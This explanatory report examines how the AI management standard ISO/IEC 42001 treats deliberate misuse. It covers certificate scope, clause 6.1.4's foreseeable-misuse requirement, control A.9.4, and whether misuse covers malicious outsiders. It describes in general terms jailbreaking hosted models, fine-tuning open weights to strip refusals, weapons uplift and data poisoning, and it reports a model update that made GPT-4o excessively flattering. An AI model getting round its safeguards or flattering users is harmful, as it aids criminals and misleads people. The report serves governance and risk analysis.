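# Deliberate misuse and open-weight release under ISO/IEC 42001

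## What does ISO/IEC 42001 certify, and how can outsiders misuse a certified provider's model?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for organisations that develop, provide or use artificial intelligence, from a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool to a company that trains large language models. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to direct its AI work. An organisation that meets these requirements can obtain a certificate from an independent auditing firm.

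Several ISO/IEC 42001 requirements start from a system's intended use, meaning the purpose its provider has declared. This approach suits a tool that sorts job applications better than a model that can write software, translate contracts and answer questions about chemistry. People the developer has never dealt with can use such a model for fraud or more serious harm, and a developer that has released it for download cannot take back the copies. Whether a certificate offers any assurance about such misuse depends first on what the certificate covers.

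### Certification of a management system

The nearest everyday comparison is ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. If a kettle maker holds an ISO 9001 certificate, auditors have checked that it finds out what customers and the law require of a kettle, specifies the product accordingly, monitors production, and traces the cause when something goes wrong, but they have not certified the kettle itself. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, says that the requirements apply to the quality management system and not to the products, and that a certificate does not imply that a product is superior or meets any product standard. A customer can reasonably expect a certified company to make conforming kettles consistently, but some may still be faulty.

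ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same arrangement to AI. The standard itself, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), defines a "management system" as the interacting parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives, together with the processes for reaching them. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a national standards body's introduction to the text, contrasts this with looking at the details of specific AI applications. Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the standard governs how an organisation runs its AI work and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. Each organisation must have its own criteria for telling acceptable from unacceptable risk, so two certified developers could reach different judgements about the same dangerous capability.

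A certificate is therefore also not a test result for a model. A developer could in principle hold a valid certificate while one of its models had weak safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or fail to help with harm. The definition of a control, a measure that maintains or changes a risk, includes a note that controls may not always have the effect their designers intended.

ISO does not issue certificates. External certification bodies carry out the audits, and a national accreditation body can confirm their competence, though accreditation is not compulsory. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Auditors' checks on misuse may differ in practice from what the standard's text requires.

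An organisation sets the scope of its own certificate. Clause 4.3 requires it to document that scope and to take into account its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, which can include anyone its decisions affect. Within those limits, a management system can cover only part of a larger entity, and "organization" in the standard then refers to that part alone. A company might certify the division that runs its paid online service and leave out the research group that publishes models for download. The certificate would be valid but would give no assurance about the published models.

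### The parts of the standard and the force of its words

The standard has three opening clauses on scope, references and definitions, then seven clauses of requirements and four annexes. ISO uses the same clause numbers and titles across its management system standards, so a company that follows ISO 9001 or the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 will find the layout familiar.

| Part | Matter | Status |
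|---|---|---|
| Clause 4 | The organisation's context and roles, interested parties, scope | Requirements |
| Clause 5 | Leadership, AI policy, responsibilities | Requirements |
| Clause 6 | Planning: risk criteria, risk assessment and treatment, impact assessment, objectives | Requirements |
| Clause 7 | Resources, competence, awareness, communication, documents | Requirements |
| Clause 8 | Operation, including the assessments planned under clause 6 | Requirements |
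| Clause 9 | Monitoring, internal audit, management review | Requirements |
| Clause 10 | Continual improvement, correction of nonconformities | Requirements |
| Annex A | 38 reference controls under nine objectives | Normative |
| Annex B | Guidance on implementing the controls | Normative |
| Annex C | Possible objectives and sources of risk | Informative |
| Annex D | Use of the management system across sectors | Informative |

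Most of the argument about misuse concerns clause 6 and its link to Annex A. An organisation first assesses its risks, then chooses how to treat them and determines which controls it needs. It compares those controls with Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing necessary, and records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. An organisation may leave out an Annex A control if it can give reasons, and it may have to add controls of its own, since the list is not exhaustive. The Annex A controls are general and cover such things as roles, data, the stages of a system's life, information for users, and relations with suppliers and customers. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a summary written for privacy professionals, calls the standard "light on detail", which will suit organisations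 that already have a framework better than those hoping to find one ready-made.

The verb in each sentence of ISO/IEC 42001 determines how binding it is. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines these verbs as part of the mandatory drafting rules for the standard. "Shall" marks a requirement, an objectively verifiable criterion that allows no deviation if an organisation wants to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a particularly suitable course that leaves others open. "May" gives permission, and "can" expresses a possibility. A note beneath a clause explains or illustrates it and cannot add a requirement. For example, Clause 4.1 states that the organisation *shall* determine its roles with respect to its AI systems. A note then lists possible roles, such as provider, developer or customer, and states that working through them can be helpful. An auditor may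 record a nonconformity, a finding that the organisation has not met a requirement, if it has determined no roles, but not just because it ignored the list in the note.

Annex B is normative, which means it contains provisions and not just background. Yet its content is guidance, and clause 6.1.3 requires only that the organisation "consider" it when implementing controls. This most naturally means that an organisation must be able to show it considered the guidance but is free to do something else. Much of the standard's material on harmful use has this same status, stronger than a suggestion but weaker than an instruction.

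The same drafting rules may also help explain why the standard sets requirements for processes. Under those rules, every requirement must be verifiable, and phrases such as "sufficiently strong" are ruled out as subjective, so "The model shall be sufficiently safe" would fail too. An auditor can, however, verify that a developer has written down its risk criteria, applied them and obtained a manager's approval for the remaining risk.

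The wording of ISO/IEC 42001 has not changed since the first edition appeared on 18 December 2023. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved it as a European standard on 13 March 2026, and the endorsement notice in the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* records that the text was approved "without any modification". National bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the catalogue entry for the British edition, confirms that the requirements and guidance are the same, so arguments about the 2023 wording also apply to the 2026 editions. Following the standard remains voluntary after European adoption unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. The European bodies wrote a different standard, EN 18286, for the quality management duties in the EU's AI Act.

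### Hosted models and published weights

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many systems. The same model may draft a letter in one product and check computer code in another. Its developer can state an intended use only in broad terms, and people might use it for far more things than they would a system built to read X-rays.

Such a model consists largely of its weights, also called parameters, which are a very large set of numbers adjusted during training to make the model perform well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can offer hosted access, keeping the weights on servers it controls while customers send requests and receive answers through an app or a programming interface. It can also publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and change them, which is called an open-weight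 release. Some developers do both, with different models or even the same one.

A developer that hosts its model can still intervene after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI models, lists the available measures: monitoring usage, limiting the rate of requests, detecting unusual activity, investigating abuse, updating the safeguards, revoking a user's access and discontinuing the model. A developer that chooses to intervene can do so quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025, the company found that an update had made the model excessively flattering, and it withdrew the update within days without users having to do anything.

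The developer has none of those controls over a downloaded copy. The person who holds the copy can retrain it, remove its safeguards, combine it with other models, connect it to tools and pass it on, without the developer's help and often without its knowledge. The developer can delete the original files, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by more than 30 countries, notes that no method exists for recalling all the copies that people have stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a malicious user has good reason not to. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that an irreversible release makes every step before it more important. Irreversible release fits poorly with a management system, which relies on monitoring, correction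 and continual improvement to fix mistakes made in planning.

None of this makes open-weight release irresponsible in itself. Open weights let people run a model privately on their own machines, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, reproduce research and audit the model independently. They also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. *MAIAM* acknowledges these benefits, although it argues against releasing the most capable models this way. But malicious users benefit from the same wide access and freedom to modify the model. The potential harm has grown as open-weight models have improved. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an interim update, put them less than a year behind the leading closed models.

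### Three cases of misuse

Deliberate misuse means using a model with intent to cause harm, as distinct from error or carelessness. Its forms vary, but three cases cover most of the differences that matter under ISO/IEC 42001. In each, the developer holds a certificate whose scope includes the model.

In the fraud case, a user opens an ordinary account on a hosted service and asks for help deceiving people out of their money. The model refuses, so the user rewords and disguises the request until the model complies. This is jailbreaking, which gets around a model's safeguards without changing its weights. Defences have improved, but the *International AI Safety Report* update described tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, still got past safeguards about half the time. The user does have an account with the developer, however, and has presumably accepted terms of use.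 If the developer keeps records and notices the pattern, it can close the account and strengthen the safeguard for all its other users.

In malicious fine-tuning, someone downloads a model's published weights and trains them a little further on examples chosen to remove its refusals. They may then upload the altered model so that others need not repeat the work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. It adds that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so technical protection can at best make removing them more laborious. The developer has no account to close and no record of what happened, and may never learn of it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore asks developers to analyse, before release, the whole range of variants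 that others might make of a model as well as the version they publish. This is a much broader analysis than an ordinary impact assessment, which would describe a single system.

**The weapons case.** A group that wants to make a biological or chemical weapon might ask a model for advice. The risk depends on uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that the group gains from using the model. Repeating a textbook provides little uplift, but patient help with the practical problems that defeat inexperienced people might provide a great deal. The group could jailbreak a hosted model or alter a downloaded one, and closed models do not necessarily offer much more help. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*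 reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. A high score on such a test does not show that the model could help a group build a weapon, and few groups are likely to try. This case differs from fraud, where attempts are common and each does limited damage, because of the number of people a weapon could kill.

In all three cases someone acts against the developer's wishes, and usually against its terms. The standard contains the phrase "foreseeable misuse", and none of these cases would surprise a developer today, though a developer might argue that such conduct falls outside its model's intended use and so outside its management system. Must a certified provider consider these cases when it assesses its models, and if so, must it act on what it finds?

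## Where does the standard speak of intended use, and where of misuse?

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a certified provider to consider foreseeable misuse when it assesses the impact of its AI systems. This is the only binding sentence in the standard that mentions the misuse of an AI system, though three passages of guidance in Annex B also mention it. Elsewhere, including in the controls on how a system is used, the standard refers to intended use or intended purpose. Some descriptions of the standard would lead a buyer to expect more about misuse. For example, EVS, Estonia's standards body, lists misuse with bias, safety and security among the risks that AI management systems help to manage.

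ISO sells the full text, so its exact wording is harder to check than a law's. The free preview of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) stops after clause 4.4, and a preview of the European edition continues into clause 6.1.1. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), India's identical adoption of the standard, gives the wording of the later clauses and the annexes. Secondary accounts mostly agree with that text, though some shorten it in ways that affect its treatment of misuse.

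### The introduction, scope and definitions

The scope clause covers organisations that provide AI products and services as well as those that use them. The introduction describes the standard's subject as issues and risks "arising from using AI in an organization", which fits a bank that screens loan applications with AI better than a developer whose model strangers use for fraud. But an introduction sets no requirements, so a developer could not rely on that phrase to avoid the requirements of a later clause.

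The phrase suggests that the drafters had in mind harm that can occur even when everyone involved is trying to use the system properly. The features of AI that the introduction highlights suggest the same, since all of them can cause such harm: automated decisions that are hard to explain, systems that learn from data instead of following rules a person wrote, and systems that go on learning while in use.

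*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) offers a likely explanation. It places ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task, and says these standards largely predate general-purpose models. Intended use is a good guide to what might go wrong with a hospital's X-ray tool, but a much poorer guide for a chatbot.

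Clause 3 defines 26 terms, but not "intended use", "intended purpose" or "misuse". It defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", and an impact assessment as covering effects on individuals, groups and societies, whether the organisation develops, provides or uses the system. Neither definition excludes deliberate harm, even by a stranger.

### Intended purpose and role in clause 4.1

Clause 4.1 requires an organisation to consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and to determine its role with respect to them. The organisation must also determine the external and internal issues that affect whether its management system can achieve its intended results. Misuse could well be such an issue for a model developer, but the clause does not mention it. The clause does require every certified organisation to determine whether climate change is relevant.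 An auditor can therefore cite clause 4.1 when asking a developer for its conclusion on climate change, but the clause has no equivalent sentence on fraud or weapons.

The notes to the clause come a little closer to addressing misuse. They list external issues an organisation might consider, such as legal requirements, "including prohibited uses of AI", and the consequences associated with a system's intended purpose and its use. A developer could reasonably include criminal use under either heading, but has no duty to do so because these are only notes.

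The choice of role also matters because, according to another note, an organisation's roles can determine which requirements and controls apply to it, and how far. A company may have several roles. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of a firm that builds its own models and also licenses other companies' tools. The firm is both a provider and a user, so its management system must cover both sets of obligations. A developer that only publishes weights might describe itself as a producer and argue that controls on the use of AI systems barely apply to it.

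### Risks to the organisation's objectives

Clause 6.1.1 requires an organisation to determine its risks and opportunities "according to" the domain and application context of the system, its intended use, and the circumstances the organisation identified under clause 4.1. This wording does not limit the exercise to risks that arise when people use the system as intended, though a developer might read it that way. Intended use is only one item in the list, and the same clause requires planning to "prevent or reduce undesired effects" without specifying who might cause them.

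The narrow reading is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model. If the intended use is help with writing, a fraudster who asks for a friendly email to a pensioner is asking for the kind of work the model was built to do. Only the sender's aim makes the email part of a fraud. A developer that left out everything beyond the intended use would still have to decide whether this request fell inside it.

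Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that fits the organisation's AI policy and objectives, produces consistent results when repeated, and identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". The organisation then analyses the consequences for itself, individuals and societies and, where applicable, the realistic likelihood of the risks. Finally, it compares the results with its risk criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

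The order of these steps affects whether misuse is assessed. The analysis covers harm to outsiders, but only from risks the organisation has already identified as bearing on an objective. Suppose a developer's objectives concern accuracy, response times and equal performance across languages. A successful fraud need not hinder any of them, because the model may have written the fraudster's email quickly, accurately and fluently. If the developer also had an objective of preventing serious criminal use, the same fraud would clearly count as a risk. Clause 6.2 requires objectives to be consistent with the AI policy and to take account of applicable requirements, but otherwise largely leaves the choice of objectives to the organisation.

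*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes a similar criticism of international AI standards in general. It argues that existing standards work tends to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, and that managing risks to those objectives is fundamentally different from dealing with risks to individuals. This criticism describes the identification step in clause 6.1.2 well. It is less fair to the analysis step, which expressly includes individuals and societies, and it does not account for the separate impact assessment in clause 6.1.4.

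A developer can also define risk in terms of harm to people. A note to clause 6.1.1 invites each organisation to adopt a view of risk that suits its context, and mentions the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety in standards. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this guide defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A developer that adopted this definition could not easily exclude a weapons scenario from its assessment by arguing that no objective was at stake.

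### Foreseeable misuse in the impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 requires the organisation to have a process for assessing how developing, providing or using AI systems could affect people and societies. The assessment must determine the potential consequences of a system's "deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse". The same "shall" applies to all three, so an assessment that described only the intended use would not meet the requirement. Davies reads the clause the same way.

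The clause refers to misuse of the AI system without specifying who misuses it. The assessment covers systems an organisation provides to others as well as those it uses itself, so the natural reading includes misuse by customers and strangers. Whether "foreseeable" covers misuse by people who set out to cause harm is a separate dispute.

The organisation must take into account the technical and societal context in which the system is deployed, and the jurisdictions that apply. This is manageable for a hospital tool but much harder for published weights, which people may run in almost any country. The organisation must then document the result and consider it in the risk assessment under clause 6.1.2. Misuse can therefore be considered in the rest of the management system even where the organisation would not have identified it from its objectives, although this duty to consider a finding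 is weaker than a requirement to act.

Clause 8.4 requires organisations to carry out these assessments at planned intervals and when they propose significant changes. Publishing the weights of a model previously available only through a hosted service would surely be such a change.

Dhiman describes the assessment as a requirement for systems with a high potential impact, but Clause 6.1.4 contains no such threshold. The idea may come from the guidance in B.5.2, which recommends that an organisation's procedures set out when it should perform an assessment. The suggested factors are how critical the intended purpose and context are, the complexity and level of automation of the technology, and the sensitivity of the data. A developer who relied heavily on the first factor could treat a chatbot meant for everyday writing as a low priority, despite what a malicious user might do with it. That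 would be risky in an audit, because Clause 6.1.4 is binding, requires the assessment to cover misuse, and has no exemption for harmless purposes.

### Misuse in the guidance on impact controls

Annex A contains four controls on impact assessment. A.5.2 requires a process, A.5.3 requires the organisation to document the results and keep them for a defined period, A.5.4 covers impacts on individuals and groups, and A.5.5 covers impacts on societies. They apply throughout a system's life cycle, and none of them mentions misuse. A developer that justified excluding all four in its statement of applicability would still have to assess misuse, because clause 6.1.4 requires it and cannot be excluded that way.

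Misuse reappears in the guidance in Annex B, in much weaker language. B.5.3 lists items that an organisation "should consider documenting", and introduces the list with "can include". The first item is the system's intended use and any "reasonable foreseeable misuse". *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024), which drew on several frameworks for its template, includes the same item in its summary of the standard. Under B.5.3 alone, an organisation could consider documenting foreseeable misuse and decide not to. Clause 6.1.4 mostly prevents this, because it requires the organisation to document the result of an assessment that must cover misuse.

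The guidance on individuals, B.5.4, includes safety and health, financial consequences, security and human rights among the areas to consider, and all of these matter to the victim of a fraud or an attack. But the expectations it describes evaluating are those of people who use the system and people whose personal data the system processes. A pensioner who receives a fraudulent email may belong to neither group. The control covers individuals in general, so a developer that considered only its users and data subjects would be relying too heavily on the guidance.

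B.5.5, on societal impacts, contains the standard's most direct language about malicious users. It recommends that an organisation "analyse how actors can misuse AI systems", and the word "actors" is not confined to customers. The surrounding text mentions people using AI to influence elections and to make deepfakes that can lead to unrest, both of which are deliberate acts. But its examples of misuse also include systems that prevent people from obtaining loans or insurance, where the culprit is likely to be a lender rather than a criminal. An earlier list of possible impacts includes national security, but the text does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

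This recommendation is easy to miss because it comes under the heading "Other information", after the main implementation guidance for the control. The British consultancy AvISO's page on A.5.5 reproduces the list of societal impacts but leaves out the later passage. A company using that page to prepare for certification would see mentions of misinformation and national security, but no recommendation to analyse how people might misuse its systems. Even a company with the full text has some freedom over whether to follow the recommendation, because under B.1 organisations need not justify in the statement of applicability which guidance they follow.

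### Whose use does A.9.4 cover?

Readers might more readily look for rules on misuse among the controls on use, which cover responsible and intended use. A.9.2 requires an organisation to define and document processes for the responsible use of AI systems, and A.9.3 requires it to set objectives for responsible use. A.9.4 requires it to ensure that a system is used according to its "intended uses" and its accompanying documentation. Davies shortens A.9.4 to a rule that the system must be used as intended.

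On the broadest reading, A.9.4 makes a developer responsible for how anyone uses its system. The control does not specify whose use it covers, and "ensure" is a strong word. Jailbreaking a hosted model is not an intended use, nor is fine-tuning published weights to remove the model's refusals, so on this reading either would put the developer in breach.

The context points to a narrower meaning. The stated objective of the whole group of controls is that "the organization uses AI systems responsibly" and in line with its own policies. The guidance on A.9.2 covers deciding whether to use a particular system, with examples such as approvals, cost and approved sources. The guidance on A.9.4 recommends following the instructions when deploying a system and making sure the data suits it. If correct deployment still raises concerns, the organisation should inform the relevant staff and any third-party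 supplier. This is advice for the hospital that bought the X-ray tool, which would clearly fail A.9.4 if it used a tool documented for adult patients on children.

A table published by NIST, the US standards agency, supports the narrower reading. It matches parts of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The guidance on A.9.4 is paired with defining a system's business context, mapping legal risks, including those from third-party components, and deciding whether development or deployment should go ahead. These are decisions for the organisation itself. The table gives no reasons for its pairings, so it can only show how its compilers understood the control.

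The broad reading of A.9.4 would also make certification impossible for almost every provider of a general-purpose model, because one successful attack would be enough for a nonconformity. No developer can ensure that everyone with a copy of its weights follows the documentation, and even a hosted service cannot stop every jailbreak.

The control still partly covers hosted services, because a company that runs a model on its own servers is operating the system as well as providing it. The guidance recommends monitoring that operation and keeping logs that can show the system "is being used as intended". AvISO reproduces this part in full. In the fraud case, an auditor could fairly ask a developer how its logs would reveal an account sending thousands of deceptive messages. The developer might reply that the control concerns its own conduct, and the text does not settle the matter. When someone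 runs a downloaded copy on their own computer, the developer is not operating that copy and has no logs to examine, so the best reading of A.9.4 is that it does not cover that person's conduct.

Unlike an impact assessment, A.9.4 takes the intended use as given and requires the organisation to keep to it. It does not require anyone to consider how someone might use the system for other purposes, and neither the A.9 controls nor their guidance mentions misuse.

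### Risk sources in Annex C

Annex C, which imposes no requirements, suggests objectives and sources of risk and warns that its lists are not exhaustive. The seven risk sources are:

- the complexity of the environment in which a system operates
- lack of transparency and explainability
- the level of automation
- machine learning, including the quality of data and how people collect it
- hardware faults
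- problems during the system's life cycle, such as flawed design or poor maintenance
- the readiness of the technology

The list does not include malicious use of a working system. The closest entry, on machine learning, mentions data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. That attacker interferes with the model, whereas the fraudster in the first case wants it to work well. The guidance on a system's life cycle similarly includes data poisoning and model theft among its examples of security threats. A developer could follow all of these suggestions and protect its model from attack without considering how a customer might use the model to attack someone else.

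Annex C, which suggests objectives, mentions misuse once, under privacy, where the word refers to the misuse of personal data. The annex also suggests safety as an objective, and adopting it would give a developer a reason to identify weapons risks under clause 6.1.2. However, the annex describes safety as the expectation that a system will not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". A developer could define those conditions as normal use, so the objective would help with misuse only if the developer chose to include hostile use.

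For more detail, the annex refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance standard on AI risk management. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, lists the same seven headings for risk sources and adds none for misuse. A team that built its risk register from these headings could therefore appear thorough while omitting all three misuse cases. This may matter in practice, since Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

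### The provisions side by side

Misuse appears in the standard mainly in the impact assessment, and the controls on use add little about outsiders. However, the guidance in B.8.2 makes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" one criterion for deciding what information to give users, and the guidance in B.6.2.6 recommends considering whether unanticipated uses of a system are appropriate, without calling them misuse. In the table, "unless excluded" means an organisation may omit the control if it justifies doing so.

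| Provision | Content | Mandatory? | Mentions misuse of AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Risks from using AI in an organisation | No | No |
| Clause 4.1 | Consider intended purpose and determine roles | Yes | No |
| Clause 6.1.1 | Determine risks according to context and intended use | Yes | No |
| Clause 6.1.2 | Identify risks that affect AI objectives, then analyse their consequences | Yes | No |
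| Clause 6.1.4 | Assess deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse | Yes | Yes |
| A.5.2 to A.5.5 | Assess and document impacts on people and societies | Unless excluded | No |
| B.5.3 and B.5.5 | Consider documenting foreseeable misuse; analyse how actors can misuse systems | No, but the organisation must consider the guidance | Yes |
| A.9.2 to A.9.4 | Set processes and objectives for responsible use; keep to intended uses | Unless excluded | No |
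| Annex C | Possible objectives and risk sources | No | No, only misuse of personal data |

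## Does "foreseeable misuse" include deliberate harm by outsiders?

Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 contains the standard's only binding sentence on misuse, but clause 3 doesn't define "misuse" or "intended use", so readers have to interpret the term themselves. On a narrow reading, misuse covers only people who use a system wrongly through error, haste or ignorance, such as a clerk who runs a child's scan through a tool built for adults. A broader reading also includes people who use a system to do harm. Under the narrow reading, a developer could complete its impact assessment without considering fraud or weapons.

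The word "foreseeable" does not settle whether misuse includes deliberate harm by outsiders. Clause 6.1.4 uses "foreseeable" without "reasonably", while the guidance in B.8.2 uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This looks like uneven drafting. If the difference has any effect, it makes the binding clause slightly wider than the guidance.

### Definitions a reader could borrow

Clause 3 of ISO/IEC 42001 adopts the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). That vocabulary apparently does not define "intended use" or "reasonably foreseeable misuse". ISO/IEC 42005, the later standard on impact assessments, adopts the same vocabulary but adds its own definitions of both terms, which would be unnecessary if ISO/IEC 22989 already defined them.

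The phrase "foreseeable misuse" comes from product safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a product or system in a way the supplier did not intend, but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Standing on a swivel chair to change a light bulb is an example. The definition does not depend on the user's motive, but its notes give the elderly, children and people with disabilities as examples of users to consider, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of accidents. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to Guide 51 but does not adopt its definitions.

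ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, has almost the same definition, and a note in its 2019 edition adds that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. That rules out the simplest version of the narrow reading, in which misuse means only mistakes. But a person can intend to depart from the instructions without intending to hurt anyone. A nurse who silences an alarm that keeps going off for no reason misuses the monitor on purpose, perhaps believing that this helps the patient. The note clearly covers the nurse, but it is less clear whether it covers someone who deliberately poisons a patient.

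Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. This definition also does not mention motive, and it refers to human behaviour in general, not just the behaviour of users. The Act takes the intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so a provider's description of its product partly determines what counts as misuse.

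ISO/IEC 42005 is the standard most closely related to ISO/IEC 42001, because it gives guidance on the same kind of impact assessment. The published version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers people and societies that an AI system "and its foreseeable applications" can affect. Section 6.8.3 deals with system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse together. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer or provider did not intend, but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". The draft dates from four months before publication, and ISO normally makes only editorial changes after that stage.

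The words "intended users" narrow the definition considerably. The draft cites Guide 51 as its source and lists two changes, "AI system" for "product or system" and "AI system developer or provider" for "supplier". It does not list the change from human behaviour to the behaviour of intended users, and its first note still explains the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour". The committee may have meant to exclude outsiders, or it may have changed the wording without considering them. Another note states that definitions can vary between application areas.

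| Source | Whose behaviour counts | Deliberate misuse | Status under ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | People in general | No condition about motive | In the bibliography; definition not imported |
| ISO 14971 | People in general | Can be intentional | None; written for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 3(13) | People in general, and other systems | No condition about motive | A legal definition, for the purposes of the Act |
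| ISO/IEC 42005, final draft | Intended users | No condition about motive | Later guidance; not binding |

### The case for the narrow reading

The best evidence for the narrow reading is the phrase "intended users" in the draft of ISO/IEC 42005. The same subcommittee prepared ISO/IEC 42005 and ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex to ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to use the two together. If the committee thinks of misuse as something that intended users do, it doesn't seem to include harm by a criminal the developer never wanted as a customer. But ISO/IEC 42005 appeared 17 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so it shows how the committee later used "foreseeable misuse" and can only suggest what the term meant in 2023.

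Excluding deliberate harm can also be defended on principle. A knife manufacturer should foresee that cooks will have wet hands and shape the handle accordingly, but few people would expect its safety file to assess the risk of murder, which is the murderer's act and a matter for criminal law. The usual remedies in product safety fit this division. Guide 51 lists three: safe design, protective devices and information for users. A better handle or a clearer warning helps someone who wants to avoid an injury, but a warning won't stop someone who means to cause one.

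Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, analysed the draft law with the help of Guide 51 and gives a related reason for setting limits. Schuett argues that leaving out unforeseeable misuse gives providers legal certainty by making them responsible only for risks they can control. A developer might extend this argument to crime, since it can't control a criminal's aims or, once it has published the weights, the criminal's computer.

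The extension is weaker than the original argument. A developer that hosts its model has considerable control over what a fraudster can do with it, and a developer that publishes weights still controls the decision to publish. The AI Act also deals with control separately from its definition of misuse, in Article 9(3), which limits the risk management duties to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such limit. It requires an organisation to determine consequences, and a developer can describe the consequences of a crime without accepting responsibility for it.

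Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 also covers systems that an organisation provides to others, which weakens the argument that the introduction's reference to using AI in an organisation excludes crimes by strangers. The guidance has a separate term, "security threats", for attacks on an AI system such as data poisoning and model theft. A developer could infer that the drafters meant "misuse" for something more innocent, but they would have needed another word for using a working system to attack people, and "misuse" is the obvious one.

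A general-purpose model could contribute to almost any crime that involves writing, planning or code, and no developer could assess them all. The word "foreseeable" narrows the task somewhat, and developers could group similar crimes together. Schuett proposes a rule of thumb for the draft AI Act that would also work here: the greater the potential impact, the more effort a provider should put into foreseeing it. Under this rule, a developer could cover fake homework excuses in a paragraph but study biological weapons for several months.

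### The case for the broad reading

The natural starting point for an undefined word is its ordinary meaning, and in ordinary English "misuse" can include deliberate wrongdoing. A treasurer who misuses a charity's funds, for example, has probably done so on purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the word this way in Annex C, where the "misuse or disclosure" of health records can harm the people concerned. Specialists in AI risk often go further and use the word mainly for malice. Schuett, for example, divides AI risks into accident, misuse and structural risks, and gives "malicious use" as another name for misuse.

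The guidance in B.5.5 on how actors can misuse AI systems comes soon after a sentence on election interference and deepfakes, which is good evidence that "misuse" in this document includes deliberate harm by outsiders. On the narrow reading, the word would cover political forgery in Annex B but not in clause 6.1.4, although both passages concern the same assessment. That difference would make sense if the annex were meant to recommend more than the clause requires, but nothing in the text indicates this.

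The duty to assess effects on societies also supports the broad reading, though less strongly. Large-scale fraud or a disinformation campaign can damage trust well beyond its immediate victims, while individual errors usually harm individuals. But innocent errors can also harm a society when many people make them. For example, the effect on public health could be serious if millions of people relied on a chatbot for medical advice it was never designed to give.

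Clause 6.1.4, in the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, also covers the consequences of providing and deploying an AI system. Giving the public access to a capable model also gives criminals access, so the crimes they commit with it are arguably a consequence of providing and deploying it, even if "misuse" refers only to mistakes. The narrow reading therefore has less practical value for a developer, because another part of the same clause may still cover those crimes.

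Security engineers have long put malicious and accidental misuse on the same list. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, adapted this practice for AI. They define a "misuse case" as a way in which an adversary or an intended user could misuse a system, whether maliciously or by accident. Their "adversary" can be an external attacker, an unintended user or an intended user who takes harmful actions. A team that follows their guidance:

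- lists misuse cases as well as intended uses, with security staff taking part
- records whether each case is a way to attack the AI system or a way to use the system to attack someone else
- adds the cases to its risk assessments or risk register
- repeats the exercise throughout the system's life, for instance at least once a year.

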